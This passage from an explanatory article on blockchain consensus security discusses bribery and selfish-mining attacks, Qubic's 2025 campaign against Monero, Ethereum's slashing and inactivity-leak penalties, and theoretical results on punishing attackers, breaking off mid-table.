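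Spreading hash power over more pools makes bribery easier in this model. Suppose the attacker's block competes with a single rival block, and the attacker adds a bribe just big enough to tempt the other pools. The pool that found the rival block keeps working on it to save its reward, and the rest mine on the attacker's block. An attacker with 20% of the hash power ends up with 90% on its branch if it faces eight pools of 10% each, but only 60% if it faces two pools of 40% each.

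Bitcoin could remove the profit by counting orphaned blocks when it sets the difficulty. But Sarenche and colleagues describe a version of the attack that creates no orphaned blocks, in which the attacker pays pools to work on an easier puzzle on another platform. The loss of hash power looks the same as if miners had switched off their machines.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin described an attack in which the briber expects to pay nothing. It is called the P + ε attack, after a voting game in which voters in the majority each earn a prize P and everyone else earns nothing. Mining has the same structure, since a block earns R on the winning branch and nothing on the losing one.

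Alice makes a single promise: anyone who mines on her branch and loses will receive R + ε from her, where ε is now a small sum of money. She promises nothing to those who mine on her branch and win, because they collect the ordinary reward. For a block, a miner's payoffs are:

| | Honest branch wins | Alice's branch wins |
|---|---|---|
| Mine on the honest branch | R | 0 |
| Mine on Alice's branch | R + ε, paid by Alice | R |

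Mining on Alice's branch pays more in both columns, by ε in one and by R in the other. It is therefore a dominant strategy, so a miner does not need to guess what the others will do. If all miners reason this way, Alice's branch wins and she owes them nothing. To cover 20 blocks at $250,000 each, she still has to put up a little over $5 million, which she gets back afterwards.

The argument needs three premises, and each is open to challenge.

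Miners must believe that Alice will pay. She owes them only if the attack fails, when she has least to gain from paying. Newman, whose own scheme for bribing miners also depends on credible commitment, argues that an attacker with enough at stake will keep paying during the attack. That argument does not cover a debt that arises after the attack has failed. A contract with a locked deposit would make the promise credible, provided it can verify who mined on the losing branch and holds enough to pay them all. However, a public deposit of that size would also warn the victim.

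For the attack to work, the miners must also decide separately. A coalition could exploit Alice's offer by keeping, for example, 60% of its hash power on the honest branch and sending the other 40% to hers. The honest branch would win, the miners on her branch would collect her deposit, and the coalition could share it. This takes considerable trust, because each member would rather be in the group that gets paid, and the attack succeeds if too many switch to Alice's branch.

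Bob could counter-bribe without a coalition by copying Alice's promise and offering R + ε to anyone who mines on the honest branch and loses. Each miner then does best on whichever branch loses, neither choice is dominant, and either Alice or Bob will have to pay. Bob can also pay miners outright, and should be willing to spend up to the full value of the disputed payment. The miners who found the original blocks stand to lose k rewards, so they have a reason to contribute as well. Against such resistance, an ordinary bribery attack costs at least kR instead of kεR, or $3 million instead of $60,000 in the earlier example. Alice can keep other users from joining the resistance by including their payments on her branch. Bonneau disliked counter-bribing as a defence because everyone who receives large payments would have to be ready to fight back, which is much the same reason Budish gave against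 counterattacks.

Finally, the table leaves out everything a miner owns outside the game, such as coins and machines that would lose value if the attack succeeded. Including this loss would not change a small miner's choice, because the loss depends on which branch wins and so reduces both entries in the right-hand column equally. It matters only to a miner large enough to affect the result, so a large pool may refuse an offer that each of a hundred small miners would accept. The table also leaves out miners who refuse bribes on principle.

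### Qubic's campaign against Monero

The closest real case is the subsidized pool run by Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks. In 2025 it used them to mine Monero, a coin designed for private payments. According to *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025), Qubic reported selling the monero it mined and using the proceeds to buy back and destroy its own QUBIC tokens and to pay its miners bonuses. This resembles Bonneau's pool that pays above the market rate, with buyers of QUBIC helping to fund the premium. Miners could join simply because the pool paid better, without agreeing to an attack.

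A participant in the online discussion *Qubic attack on Monero* (2025) argued that Monero was an easy target because people mine it on ordinary processors, which don't protect a network the way specialized machines do. Dan Dadybayo, an analyst quoted in The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy*, put Monero's total mining rewards at about $130,000 a day and estimated that another $7,000 to $10,000 a day could buy a majority of its hashrate, a premium of only 5% to 8%. The estimate assumes that most miners would switch pools for that premium.

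Many did switch. Qubic's share rose from under 2% to over 10% in the weeks after 18 May, according to *Qubic Just Mined Monero and Redefined What Proof of Work Can Be*, a promotional release in The Defiant. DL News (2025) reported that the share reached as much as 40% before Monero's users organized a boycott. Dadybayo told DL News that the boycott had cut it to 10–15% by late July. On 12 August Qubic announced that it had "reached 51% of Monero's hashrate dominance", as quoted in The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic's Role*.

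Checking this claim was hard because Monero's blocks do not reveal who mined them. Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks from a pattern in a data field, from the jobs Qubic sent to its miners, and from records that Monero users collected. They checked the results against keys that Qubic released after each week's mining. By their count, Qubic found 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks observed in a period ending on 17 October 2025.

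| Measure | Qubic's share |
|---|---|
| Qubic's announcement of 12 August | 51% |
| Average over the whole period, Lee and Kim | 23.4% |
| Average over ten spells of probable selfish mining, Lee and Kim | 28.3% |
| Highest of those ten spells, about four hours long, Lee and Kim | 38.3% |

Qubic's share exceeded 50% in some hours, but never over a full day or week. Hourly shares are weak evidence of a majority because Monero aims for a block every two minutes, so a miner with 35% of the hash power will find more than half of an hour's 30 blocks about once every 33 hours by luck alone. *The Qubic Minority Report*, a separate statistical analysis by Deshe, similarly found no reason to think that Qubic had more than 35% in any period. Qubic therefore never sustained a majority, and probably never had one.

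Qubic still replaced recent blocks on Monero's chain. Coin Metrics' *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* describes a six-block reorganization in August. On 14 September, Qubic released a hidden branch that replaced 18 blocks, or about 36 minutes of transactions, and invalidated 117 payments, according to ForkLog (2025). One podcaster called it the largest reorganization in Monero's history. A miner with less than half of the hash rate can do this by withholding blocks and waiting for a lucky run, so a deep reorganization is not evidence that a miner has a majority.

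Selfish mining earned Qubic less than honest mining would have. During its ten periods of selfish mining, Qubic had 28.3% of the hash power but found only 25.8% of the blocks that stayed in the chain. Its blocks reached other nodes late, so they rarely chose its branch when two branches tied. Without that support, selfish mining is more profitable than honest mining only above one third of the hash power. Qubic also mistakenly mined two blocks that competed with each other on at least 11 occasions. Its withholding slowed the chain and lowered Monero's difficulty, which helped it earn about 460 extra blocks in the quieter intervals that followed. Even with those blocks, Lee and Kim found that Qubic earned 4.0% less over the periods and intervals combined than it would have from honest mining.

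Qubic's goal may not have been mining income, since the campaign brought it a great deal of publicity. If it aimed to raise the value of its token or to ruin Monero, prices give no sign that it succeeded. Between 1 August and 17 October, the QUBIC token fell by 43% and monero by 1%.

Monero's users boycotted the pool, and some also listened in on Qubic's network, reconstructed its hidden blocks, and tried to broadcast them before Qubic was ready. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and then by leaving transactions out of the templates it shared, so that nobody else could complete a block in time. A call for comments titled *Monero community input needed* proposed a stronger defence, temporary checkpoints distributed through the internet's domain name system. These would have blocked deep reorganizations but made Monero less decentralized while they were in force.

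On 23 April 2026, Qubic announced that it had moved its mining from Monero to Dogecoin, which is mined with specialized machines, and had assigned its ordinary processors to training AI, according to MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* (2026). On 26 October, Monero's hash power was only 4.9% below its January peak, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026).

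## Automatic punishment of provable misbehaviour

Validators leave a deposit with the protocol, and slashing destroys some or all of it once a block includes proof of an offence. Miners leave no deposit, so Monero's users could boycott Qubic's pool but not fine it.

A validator can avoid being slashed by refusing to sign, whereas a fall in the coin's price affects validators whether or not they signed. A briber therefore has to compensate each validator who signs for the stake it could lose.

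The threat of punishment works only if an attack always leaves enough evidence. Accountable safety guarantees that if two conflicting blocks both become final, anyone can prove that validators holding at least a specified share of the stake broke the rules. In Ethereum this share is one third. No such proof can exist against a validator that followed the rules. Conflicting blocks can still become final, but the attack has a minimum cost for those who carry it out.

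### Why at least a third must be guilty

Suppose 90 validators have equal stakes, and a block becomes final when 60 of them vote for it. If two conflicting blocks each get 60 votes, that makes 120 votes from 90 validators, so at least 30 validators voted for both.

More generally, let T be the total stake, and let A and B be the amounts of stake that voted for the two blocks. Each is at least two thirds of T, so the stake that voted for both is at least

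A + B − T ≥ 2T/3 + 2T/3 − T = T/3.

The evidence against each of these validators is a pair of signed messages. Anyone with the validator's public key can check the signatures without trusting the accuser or knowing when the messages arrived.

This covers two blocks that compete in the same round of voting. An attacker could also finalize one branch now and a conflicting one an hour later, in different rounds. Casper FFG, the part of Ethereum's protocol that makes blocks final, has two rules that together cover both cases. Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, set them out. In each vote for a link, the earlier checkpoint is the source and the later one the target. A checkpoint's height is its position in the sequence of checkpoints. The rules forbid a validator to do either of the following:

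- **Vote twice for the same target height.** For example, a validator votes for the link from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5 on one branch, then for a link from 4 to a different checkpoint 5 on another branch.
- **Surround one of its votes with another.** For example, a validator votes for the link from 5 to 6 on one branch and for a link from 4 to 7 on another. The longer link starts before the shorter one and ends after it.

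To see why these are enough, suppose checkpoint 5 on one branch is final, which means that two thirds of the stake voted for the link from 5 to 6. Suppose a conflicting branch later finalizes checkpoint 9. If that branch has a justified checkpoint at height 5 or 6, two thirds of the stake voted for it, so at least a third voted twice for the same height. Otherwise, one of the branch's links must jump from height 4 or below to height 7 or above, surrounding the link from 5 to 6. Two thirds of the stake voted for each of these links, so at least a third voted for both.

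According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes the protocol Ethereum adopted, researchers have checked the proof with the Coq proof assistant. Buterin and Griffith also proved that if validators holding two thirds of the stake follow the rules, they can always finalize a new checkpoint without breaking either one.

The overlap argument depends on both votes drawing on the same set of validators. If the set changed completely between votes, the two groups might have no members in common. Buterin and Griffith therefore proposed that a link should need votes from two thirds of the outgoing validators and two thirds of the incoming ones.

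### What Ethereum takes from an offender

Ethereum changed its penalties in the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. The *Electra* specification, which covers the part of the upgrade that governs validators, lists the current amounts.

An offender immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. The proposer that includes the evidence receives the same amount. Before Pectra, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH for the same validator. Pectra also raised the maximum balance on which a validator can earn rewards to 2,048 ETH, so that large operators could merge many validators into one. At the old rate, a single mistake by a merged validator with the maximum balance would have cost 64 ETH instead of 0.5 ETH. In a design note, mikeneuder argued that penalties should be high for critical attacks without making such mergers needlessly risky.

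Ethereum then removes the validator and locks the rest of its balance for 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days. During this time, Ethereum treats the validator as absent, whatever the validator does. eth2book's *Slashing* puts the cost of being treated as absent at up to 0.083 ETH when there are 500,000 validators with 32 ETH each. With the 43.8 million ETH that validators had staked in September 2026, the same formula gives about 0.05 ETH.

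The correlation penalty comes halfway through the 36 days. It depends on how much other stake Ethereum has slashed within about 18 days on either side of the offence. If B is the validator's balance, S the total stake slashed in that period and T all active stake, the penalty is

min(B, 3 × S/T × B).

If validators with 1% of the stake are slashed together, each loses three times that share, or 3% of its balance. If they hold 33%, each loses 99%, and if they hold one third or more, each loses its entire balance.

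| Stake slashed together | Correlation penalty | Loss on 32 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| One validator with 32 ETH | almost nothing | less than 0.0001 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 ETH |
| 33% | 99% | 31.68 ETH |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ETH |

The total loss grows with the square of the share of stake held by the slashed validators. Slashing validators who hold 1% of all stake destroys 0.03% of all stake, while slashing validators who hold a third destroys the whole third.

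The formula treats a lone offence as an accident and many simultaneous offences as an attack. The record supports leniency towards lone offenders. As far as eth2book could determine, nearly every slashing on Ethereum happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps hoping to stay online if one failed. But simultaneous offences can also be accidental, and a bug that made a third of validators vote twice would cost honest operators their entire stake.

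Leniency can also reduce what a briber has to pay. Ethereum's penalties become severe only when a large share of the stake breaks the rules at about the same time. A validator that expects everyone else to refuse a bribe therefore risks only about 0.06 ETH by voting twice, while one that expects a third of the stake to join in risks all 32 ETH. Budish and colleagues cite an argument by Deb and coauthors that bribes would have to be large if even a lone deviation brought severe punishment.

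### Draining validators who do not vote

Validators who block finality by staying silent leave no signatures to use as evidence. Ethereum's inactivity leak, which starts after more than four epochs without finality, therefore drains the stake of absent validators regardless of why they are absent.

eth2book's *Inactivity leak* explains that every validator has an inactivity score. During a leak, the score rises by 4 for each epoch in which the validator doesn't cast a correct and timely vote for a checkpoint, and falls by 1 for each epoch in which it does. A validator that votes at least 80% of the time can therefore keep its score near zero. In each epoch, a validator loses its score times its balance, divided by about 67 million.

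The score of a validator that stays offline rises steadily, so its losses accelerate. If it starts with balance B, then after t epochs it has approximately

B × e^(−t²/2²⁵)

left. After 4,096 epochs, or 18.2 days, this is 60.7% of the original balance.

Finality returns when the validators who still vote hold two thirds of the remaining stake. If a share f of the stake is offline, each offline balance must shrink to (1 − f)/2f of its original size. Combining the two formulas gives these rough figures:

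| Stake offline | Time until finality returns | Loss for offline validators |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | less than 5 days | 3% or less |
| 40% | about 2 weeks | about 25% |
| 50% | about 3 weeks | about 50% |

An attacker with just over a third of the stake can therefore halt finality for a few days at a modest cost. Ethereum also ejects validators whose balances fall too low, but Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* calculates that the exit queue would take months to clear if more than a third of validators had to leave. In practice, the shrinking balances restore finality.

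The first leak on Ethereum's main network came on 12 May 2023, when finality stopped for nine epochs, or nearly an hour. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*, participation fell to 30.7% in one epoch, the lowest recorded up to then.

Because the inactivity leak requires no proof of guilt, it can punish honest validators. An attacker might knock other validators offline or censor their votes, and keep voting while the victims' stakes shrink. Ethereum reduces the incentive for this attack by paying no attestation rewards during a leak.

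The leak also creates an exception to accountable safety. Suppose a network failure splits the validators into two halves that cannot communicate. On each branch, the absent half loses stake until the present half holds two thirds of the stake. The two branches can then finalize conflicting checkpoints, although no validator has voted twice. The overlap proof does not apply because the branches no longer assign validators the same stakes. Buterin and Griffith suggested that validators favour whichever finalized checkpoint they saw first. eth2book describes a permanent split as an accepted outcome if nobody can repair the failure within a few weeks.

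### When can a protocol punish only the attacker?

Even with proof of guilt, punishment may come too late or hit the wrong people. Changing Bitcoin's mining algorithm after an attack would ruin honest miners along with the attacker. To separate this kind of punishment from slashing, Budish and colleagues define a property called "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC. A protocol has it if two conditions hold:

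- Honest participants can always recover the full value of what they invested.
- After any attack that makes honest participants confirm conflicting transactions, there comes a time when the attackers can recover only part of what they invested.

The definition holds market prices fixed, so a crash in the coin's price does not count as punishment. It also excludes the attacker's gains elsewhere, such as from a double spend or a short position. A protocol with the property may therefore still be worth attacking if those gains exceed the confiscated stake.

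Whether any protocol can have the property depends on who is online and how reliably messages arrive. Budish and colleagues proved three theorems:

| Honest participants | Message delays | Attacker's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Known maximum | One half or more | No protocol is EAAC |
| All those with stake are online | No known maximum | One third or more | No protocol is EAAC |
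| All those with stake are online | Known maximum | Less than two thirds | Some proof-of-stake protocol with slashing is EAAC |

For the case where honest participants may go offline, the proof uses two symmetric groups, X and Y, with equal resources. X is malicious, so it ignores Y and privately behaves as honest participants would if Y had gone offline. A protocol that tolerates absences must keep confirming transactions in both groups, so X and Y end up with conflicting records. X then publishes everything it withheld.

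Someone who joins later sees two equally plausible histories. Any rule that punished X would also punish X in the mirror-image case, where X is honest and Y is malicious. The theorem therefore covers Bitcoin and proof-of-stake systems that just follow the longest chain. It cannot extend to attackers with less than half the resources, because a protocol like Bitcoin's already prevents such conflicts when the network is reliable.

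This time, messages may take arbitrarily long, and three groups, X, Y and Z, each hold a third of the stake. X and Z are honest, but a network failure delays all messages between them. Y is malicious and communicates with both, while pretending to each that it hears nothing from the other.

To X, it appears that Z, which holds about a third of the stake, has crashed. A protocol that can survive the loss of almost a third has to continue, so X and Y confirm transactions without Z. In the same way, Z and Y confirm conflicting transactions without X. Before X and Z can compare records, Y withdraws its stake and sells it. By the time honest participants see the evidence, Y has no stake left to confiscate, and a collapse in price would not hurt it either.

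**When the maximum delay is known.** Budish and colleagues designed a protocol that works when an attacker controls less than two thirds of the stake. It has two time limits: a short one of perhaps seconds for normal operation, and a long one of perhaps days or weeks for emergencies, when people may have to pass messages outside the network. The protocol extends Tendermint, in which validators vote on each block in two stages, by adding a third stage so that evidence of a conflict reaches every honest validator in time.

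An attacker with less than two thirds of the stake cannot finalize a block without some honest votes. The honest voters see and pass on messages that later help prove guilt. The offenders' stake stays locked until this evidence has spread. Honest validators then agree on a new starting block that cancels at least a third of the total stake.

An attacker who began with five ninths of the stake may still hold a third of what is left after the slashing and could stall an ordinary vote. The protocol therefore reaches this agreement through a slower procedure, in which each round allows for the longest delay.

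An attacker does not necessarily lose all of its stake, because it needs to break the rules with only a third of the total stake and can follow them with the rest of its own. An attacker with half of the total stake may therefore keep a third of its holdings, and one with 60% may keep 44%. No protocol of this kind can guarantee a larger loss.

A designer can extend the protection beyond two thirds by requiring more votes for each block. If a block needs 80% of the votes, two conflicting blocks must share at least 60% of the votes. But validators with just over 20% of the stake can then stop the chain by not voting.

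These results help explain Ethereum's design. To punish misbehaviour automatically, Ethereum needed both the move from proof of work to proof of stake, which gave it deposits to confiscate, and Casper, which produced evidence of misbehaviour. The inactivity leak presses validators to stay online, as the positive theorem requires. But the theorem concerns a different protocol with an extra stage of voting, so it does not prove that Ethereum has the property.

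If slashing works, the cost of an attack depends on the value of the confiscated stake rather than the cost of holding it for a few hours. This protection works even if the attack doesn't ruin the coin, unlike the protection from specialized mining machines.

### Guilt must come to light before the stake leaves

Slashing works only if honest participants learn of an offence while the offender's coins are still locked. If news of an offence can take a week to spread, a one-day withdrawal delay is too short.

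In Buterin and Griffith's design for Casper, a node that learns of an offence at time t rejects blocks with timestamps later than t + 2δ if their branch still lacks the evidence, where δ is the longest time a message needs to reach everyone. If withdrawals take longer than 4δ, offenders lose their deposits on every branch that nodes accept. Buterin and Griffith suggested a withdrawal delay of about four months. This protection depends on somebody including the evidence in a block. If attackers control block production and leave it out, honest validators may have to recover by starting a separate branch (a fork).

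Ethereum now relies mostly on an exit queue, which lets at most 256 ETH leave per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day. At that rate, a third of the ETH staked in September 2026 would have taken about eight months to leave. The first validators in an empty queue can withdraw after little more than a day, but an attack on finality requires far more stake than could leave that quickly.

Once a validator has withdrawn its stake, it has no deposit left to slash. A group that once held two thirds of the stake could then use its old keys to sign a different version of history from that time. Nodes defend against this by refusing to reverse checkpoints they have already seen finalized. A new node, or one that has been offline for too long, has seen no recent checkpoint and must get one from a source it trusts, so slashing relies on some communication outside the protocol. *Weak Subjectivity in Eth2.0* calculates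 that a node can safely stay offline for at least 27 hours, and longer under many conditions.

### Preventing conflicts without punishment

A protocol can make a double spend costly without confiscating stake. Leshno, Pass and Shi, in *Can open decentralized ledgers be economically secure?*, define economic security as the least an attacker must spend to make honest nodes accept conflicting records. In their models, Bitcoin's economic security is zero if attackers can rent hash power and close to zero if they can bribe many small miners.

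Their alternative, Stubborn Nakamoto, keeps proof of work and needs neither deposits nor evidence of guilt. It assumes that every message reaches all honest nodes within a time Δ and changes the rules for accepting a block:

1. A node waits until a block has the usual number of confirmations, then waits for a further 2Δ.
2. If it learns of a conflicting block at the same height with as many confirmations, it halts.
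3. Otherwise it treats the block as final and ignores anything that conflicts with it from then on.

An honest node accepts a confirmed block 2Δ after first seeing it. The node passes the block on as soon as it sees it, so every other honest node sees it at least Δ before the acceptance. A node about to accept a conflicting block would therefore notice the conflict and halt. As long as messages arrive within Δ, honest nodes never accept conflicting blocks, however much hash power the attacker has.

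The drawback is that an attacker with a majority can halt the system. Leshno and colleagues prove that no protocol with free entry and exit can guarantee both consistent records and continued operation against such an attacker. Budish and colleagues consider a halt the lesser evil, comparing it to a bank's computers going down for a few hours rather than money permanently vanishing from an account. But an attacker may want to halt the system, and Stubborn Nakamoto has no stake to confiscate afterwards.

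### Offences that leave no proof

Slashing requires proof that a validator signed two messages that no honest validator would sign together. It therefore cannot punish the many harmful acts that involve only one signature, or none.

A proposer that censors Alice's payment signs a single valid block, and nothing in that block disproves a claim that the payment never arrived. A validator that abstains may have joined an attack or lost its internet connection. The inactivity leak and the small penalties for missed attestations apply equally in both cases. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), a draft proposal, would raise the penalty for missed attestations when an unusual amount of stake is offline at once. Like the correlation penalty, this increase would depend on validators failing at around the same time, but it would not require proof that they signed contradictory messages.

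In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025) asked when a protocol can identify those responsible for a stall, which they define as a transaction remaining unconfirmed after a deadline. They proved that this is possible only if attackers control less than half of the validators and the network is unreliable less than half of the time. Double votes are much easier to prove. Signatures can expose them even if all but two participants are malicious, without any assumption about message delays.

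In their protocol, validators that see no progress in a round blame others for it. When the network is working, honest validators do not blame each other, so a majority cannot blame an honest validator. If the network works in most rounds, a validator that a majority blames in most rounds must be guilty. This test can miss offenders, so the full protocol first selects which rounds to count. If attackers control up to 40 of 100 validators and the network fails a third of the time, the full protocol can identify about 27 of the attackers' validators.

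This evidence is more like testimony than a pair of contradictory signatures, because it depends on an honest majority reporting what it did not receive. *SoK* (2026), a survey of Tendermint designs, adds that the method counts validators rather than their stake, so its limits apply directly only if all validators have equal voting power.

A late vote is just as ambiguous, because the validator may have waited to see which branch would win or the network may have delayed its message. A vote for the wrong branch can also be an honest mistake by a validator that received a block too late. Ethereum slashes a validator that votes for two different heads with the same source and target, but not one that casts a single vote for a branch that later loses, because that vote doesn't conflict with another vote by the same validator.

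An attacker who controls more than half of the votes can reverse blocks that are not yet final without any validator voting twice. A briber who asks only for such votes does not have to compensate validators for slashed stake.

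## Bribing validators

A validator that takes a bribe may give up a reward r for the duty it neglects. It may also lose stake s, with a probability π that somebody proves the offence and a block includes the proof. If its own choice also lowers the value of the coins it keeps by d, it should refuse any bribe smaller than

r + πs + d.

For a small validator, d is close to zero because the attack will succeed or fail regardless of what it does. The bribe it requires then depends mostly on whether the protocol can slash it for deviating. Voting twice puts up to 32 ETH at risk, which was worth about $119,000 in July 2025. A single vote for the wrong head of the chain can't be slashed, so the briber only has to replace r.

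The reward for voting for the winning head is also small. In a fork of fewer than five slots, a validator that votes for the losing head but gets its checkpoint votes right still earns 74% of the full amount, according to Soóki-Tóth and colleagues. They designed three Ethereum contracts for buying votes, exits, and influence over the random draw that picks proposers. None requires a validator to do anything slashable.

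### Votes for a competing branch

Suppose a briber is due to propose the next two blocks. The briber wants to remove a block that another proposer has just published and collect its extractable value, the profit available from choosing and ordering a block's transactions.

1. The briber pays the rational members of the current committee to vote for the new block's parent instead of the new block.
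2. In the next slot, the briber publishes its own block on top of the same parent and pays the rational members of the next committee to vote for it. Altruistic validators keep voting for the honest block.
3. In the slot after that, the briber publishes a second block on top of its first. Ethereum gives a punctual new block a temporary bonus equal to 40% of a committee's votes. If this makes the briber's branch at least as heavy as the honest one, clients switch to it.

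The honest branch has collected altruistic votes from two committees. The briber's branch has the bonus plus one committee's worth of the briber's own votes and bought votes, since the votes from step 1 went to the shared parent and favour neither branch. With α as the briber's share of the stake and β as the rational fraction of the rest, the attack works if

2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β.

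A briber with 20% of the stake needs β to be at least about 0.42, which means the briber and the validators it pays must together hold at least 53.3% of the votes. This is therefore still a majority attack. Removing two honest blocks in the same way would take more than 65% of the votes.

Buying a majority costs very little if validators are willing to sell. Using network data from 1 April 2025, Soóki-Tóth and colleagues found that the bribes total less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334, for every combination of α and β at which the attack succeeds. Ethereum had more than a million validators, so each committee had over 30,000 members. In the example with 20% of the stake, the briber pays about a third of them, at most about three cents each.

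The calculation assumes the briber gets two slots in a row. With 20% of the stake, it can expect another validator's block followed by two of its own about once per epoch. With 1%, it has to wait about a day and a half. The briber also has to know which voters are rational, because the contract names a group of validators and checks their combined signature, so one refusal would void the whole group's claim. Offers and votes have to travel quickly, and the model assumes every message arrives within four seconds.

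The attack may be less profitable than its low cost suggests. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a proposer who displaces one block gains 0.071 ETH on average. Bribes near the top of the range would exceed that gain, so an attacker would do better to wait for an unusually valuable block.

A briber needs far fewer votes if it proposes the blocks immediately before and after the honest one. It keeps its first block secret, collects paid votes for it over two slots, and then publishes that block and its votes along with the second block. If s is now the share of votes held by the briber and the validators it pays, the attack works when 2s + 0.4 > 1 − s, or s > 20%. A briber with 10% of the stake would have to buy only about one in nine of the remaining votes, so an honest majority does not prevent this version of the attack.

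### Threats in place of payments

A proposer can sometimes get the same votes by threatening validators instead of paying them. Ethereum rewards a vote for the head of the chain only if the next block includes it, and the next proposer decides what that block includes. Sarenche and colleagues call these threats commitment attacks.

In the simplest version, the next proposer tells the current committee to ignore the block just published and vote for its parent. It commits to leaving out the votes of anyone who disobeys. If fewer than 40% of the committee vote for the new block, the proposer's own block displaces it. A voter's reward for its head vote is then:

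| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | r | 0 |
| Disobey | 0 | 0 |

Obeying the briber is never worse for a voter than disobeying, and is sometimes better. But if enough voters disobey, the attack fails and none of them could gain by switching, so refusal is also an equilibrium.

A proposer that expects to control another slot later can remove this second equilibrium by threatening to leave out the same validators' votes in that slot too. Each validator has a 1 in 32 chance of voting in that slot, so obeying is worth an extra r/32 on average, whether or not the attack succeeds. Every voter therefore does better by obeying, whatever the others do.

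The threat can also extend back over several blocks. Suppose the attacker will propose in slot 3. Voters in slot 2 want the attacker to include their votes, so they support the slot 2 block only if it complies with the attacker's instructions. The slot 2 proposer needs those votes to keep its block in the chain, so it follows the instructions, which include leaving out disobedient votes from slot 1. This puts the slot 1 voters under the same pressure, and the same reasoning applies to earlier slots. In theory, one validator with the minimum stake can replace a long run of blocks with empty ones.

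The attack depends on voters believing the threat to exclude disobedient votes. Proposers earn rewards for including votes, so one that only wanted money would include the disobedient ones too. The attacker can make the threat credible by locking a deposit in a contract that destroys it if the attacker includes those votes. The deposit may not require new money, because restaking services let validators pledge their existing stake as a guarantee for other commitments.

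Large staking pools make the attack harder because a pool with many votes in a committee can organize a refusal. Sarenche and colleagues found that the attacker can still succeed against pools of limited size, but they do not consider the multi-block version a practical threat if enough voters coordinate. They propose that the next committee, rather than the next proposer, determine which votes earn rewards. Its members would sign the votes they had received on time, and a vote would earn its reward once enough members had signed it. They estimate that this would add 14 kilobytes, or 14%, to each block.

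### Paying validators to leave

The exit contract pays a validator that proves it has left. A briber might use it to weaken the network, attract the withdrawn coins to its own application, or increase its share of the remaining stake. No contract could pay miners to leave in the same way, because a miner cannot prove that its machines will stay off.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues consider an operator that has 23.9% of the stake, the share of the largest staking service, and wants one third so that it can block finality. To reach one third, it would need 317,982 other validators to leave. Rewards per validator rise as others leave, so the last one to leave gives up about 1.48 ETH a year. The bribe for each validator is the present value of nine years of this income, which is 9.23 ETH at a discount rate of 8%. Bribing all of them would cost about 2.93 million ETH, or $13.1 billion at the price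 on 20 September 2025.

The paper lists 123,611 active validators, which is fewer than the 317,982 that are supposed to leave. The figure is probably a misprint for 1,123,611, since that total gives exactly 317,982 exits.

The estimate could be too high. Validators who leave early give up less than the last one to leave, and under the paper's reward formula, a briber who adjusted the price as validators left would pay about 2.6 million ETH. The formula also leaves out what validators could earn elsewhere with the 32 ETH they get back. On the other hand, a validator could take the bribe and rejoin under a new address, and higher rewards would attract newcomers. The briber could instead pay in instalments for as long as the withdrawn coins are not moved, but the contract does not yet do this.

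Even at the lower price, bribery is an odd way to gain influence. The operator could reach one third by staking about 5.1 million ETH of its own and would keep those coins, but it could not recover what it paid in bribes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that the briber would need more than 250,000 ETH a year in outside profit to justify the bribes. The exits would also be public and slow, since the departing validators hold about 10.2 million ETH, which would take nearly six months to pass through Ethereum's exit queue.

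### Selling influence over the proposer draw

Ethereum picks proposers with a random number called RANDAO, to which every published block contributes. Each contribution is derived from the proposer's signature on the epoch number, so the proposer can only include it by publishing the block or exclude it by withholding the block. A validator that controls the last k slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2^k possible values of RANDAO, or eight if it has three slots.

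The third contract auctions this choice. Bidders specify the pattern of published and missing blocks they want, and the seller collects the money by proving from block headers that it followed the winning pattern. The bids have to cover the rewards the seller loses by skipping blocks. A briber planning to buy votes could use the auction to look for the consecutive slots it needs.

Earlier studies measured the benefit of manipulation by the number of extra blocks a validator gets to propose. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) also accounts for the blocks' value. Skipping a block costs a manipulator less if they also propose the next one, because they may be able to recover some of the profit left behind. Two consecutive blocks can also be worth more than twice as much as one. For example, if trading between two exchanges costs 0.3% in fees, the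 trade is profitable only when their prices differ by more than that, and controlling consecutive blocks gives the prices more time to drift apart.

Both effects strengthen the incentive to manipulate the draw. Their size in practice is unclear, because proposers rarely miss slots on Ethereum, so few cases show what happens to the lost profit.

### Bribes for double-signing

To reverse a final block, a briber has to persuade validators with at least a third of the stake to sign conflicting blocks. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) treats every validator as rational and distinguishes two kinds of offer. In guided bribing, the briber pays each validator that follows instructions, even if the attack fails. In effective bribing, the briber pays only if the attack succeeds. The briber pays in dollars in both cases, and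 a successful attack lowers the price of the coin.

They looked for Nash equilibria, situations in which no validator can gain by changing its own choice alone. If there is no slashing and no single validator is large enough to cause or prevent the attack, they found:

| Situation | Guided bribing | Effective bribing |
|---|---|---|
| All validators are honest | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
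| All validators take the bribe | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Some take it, but too few to succeed | Can be an equilibrium | None found |

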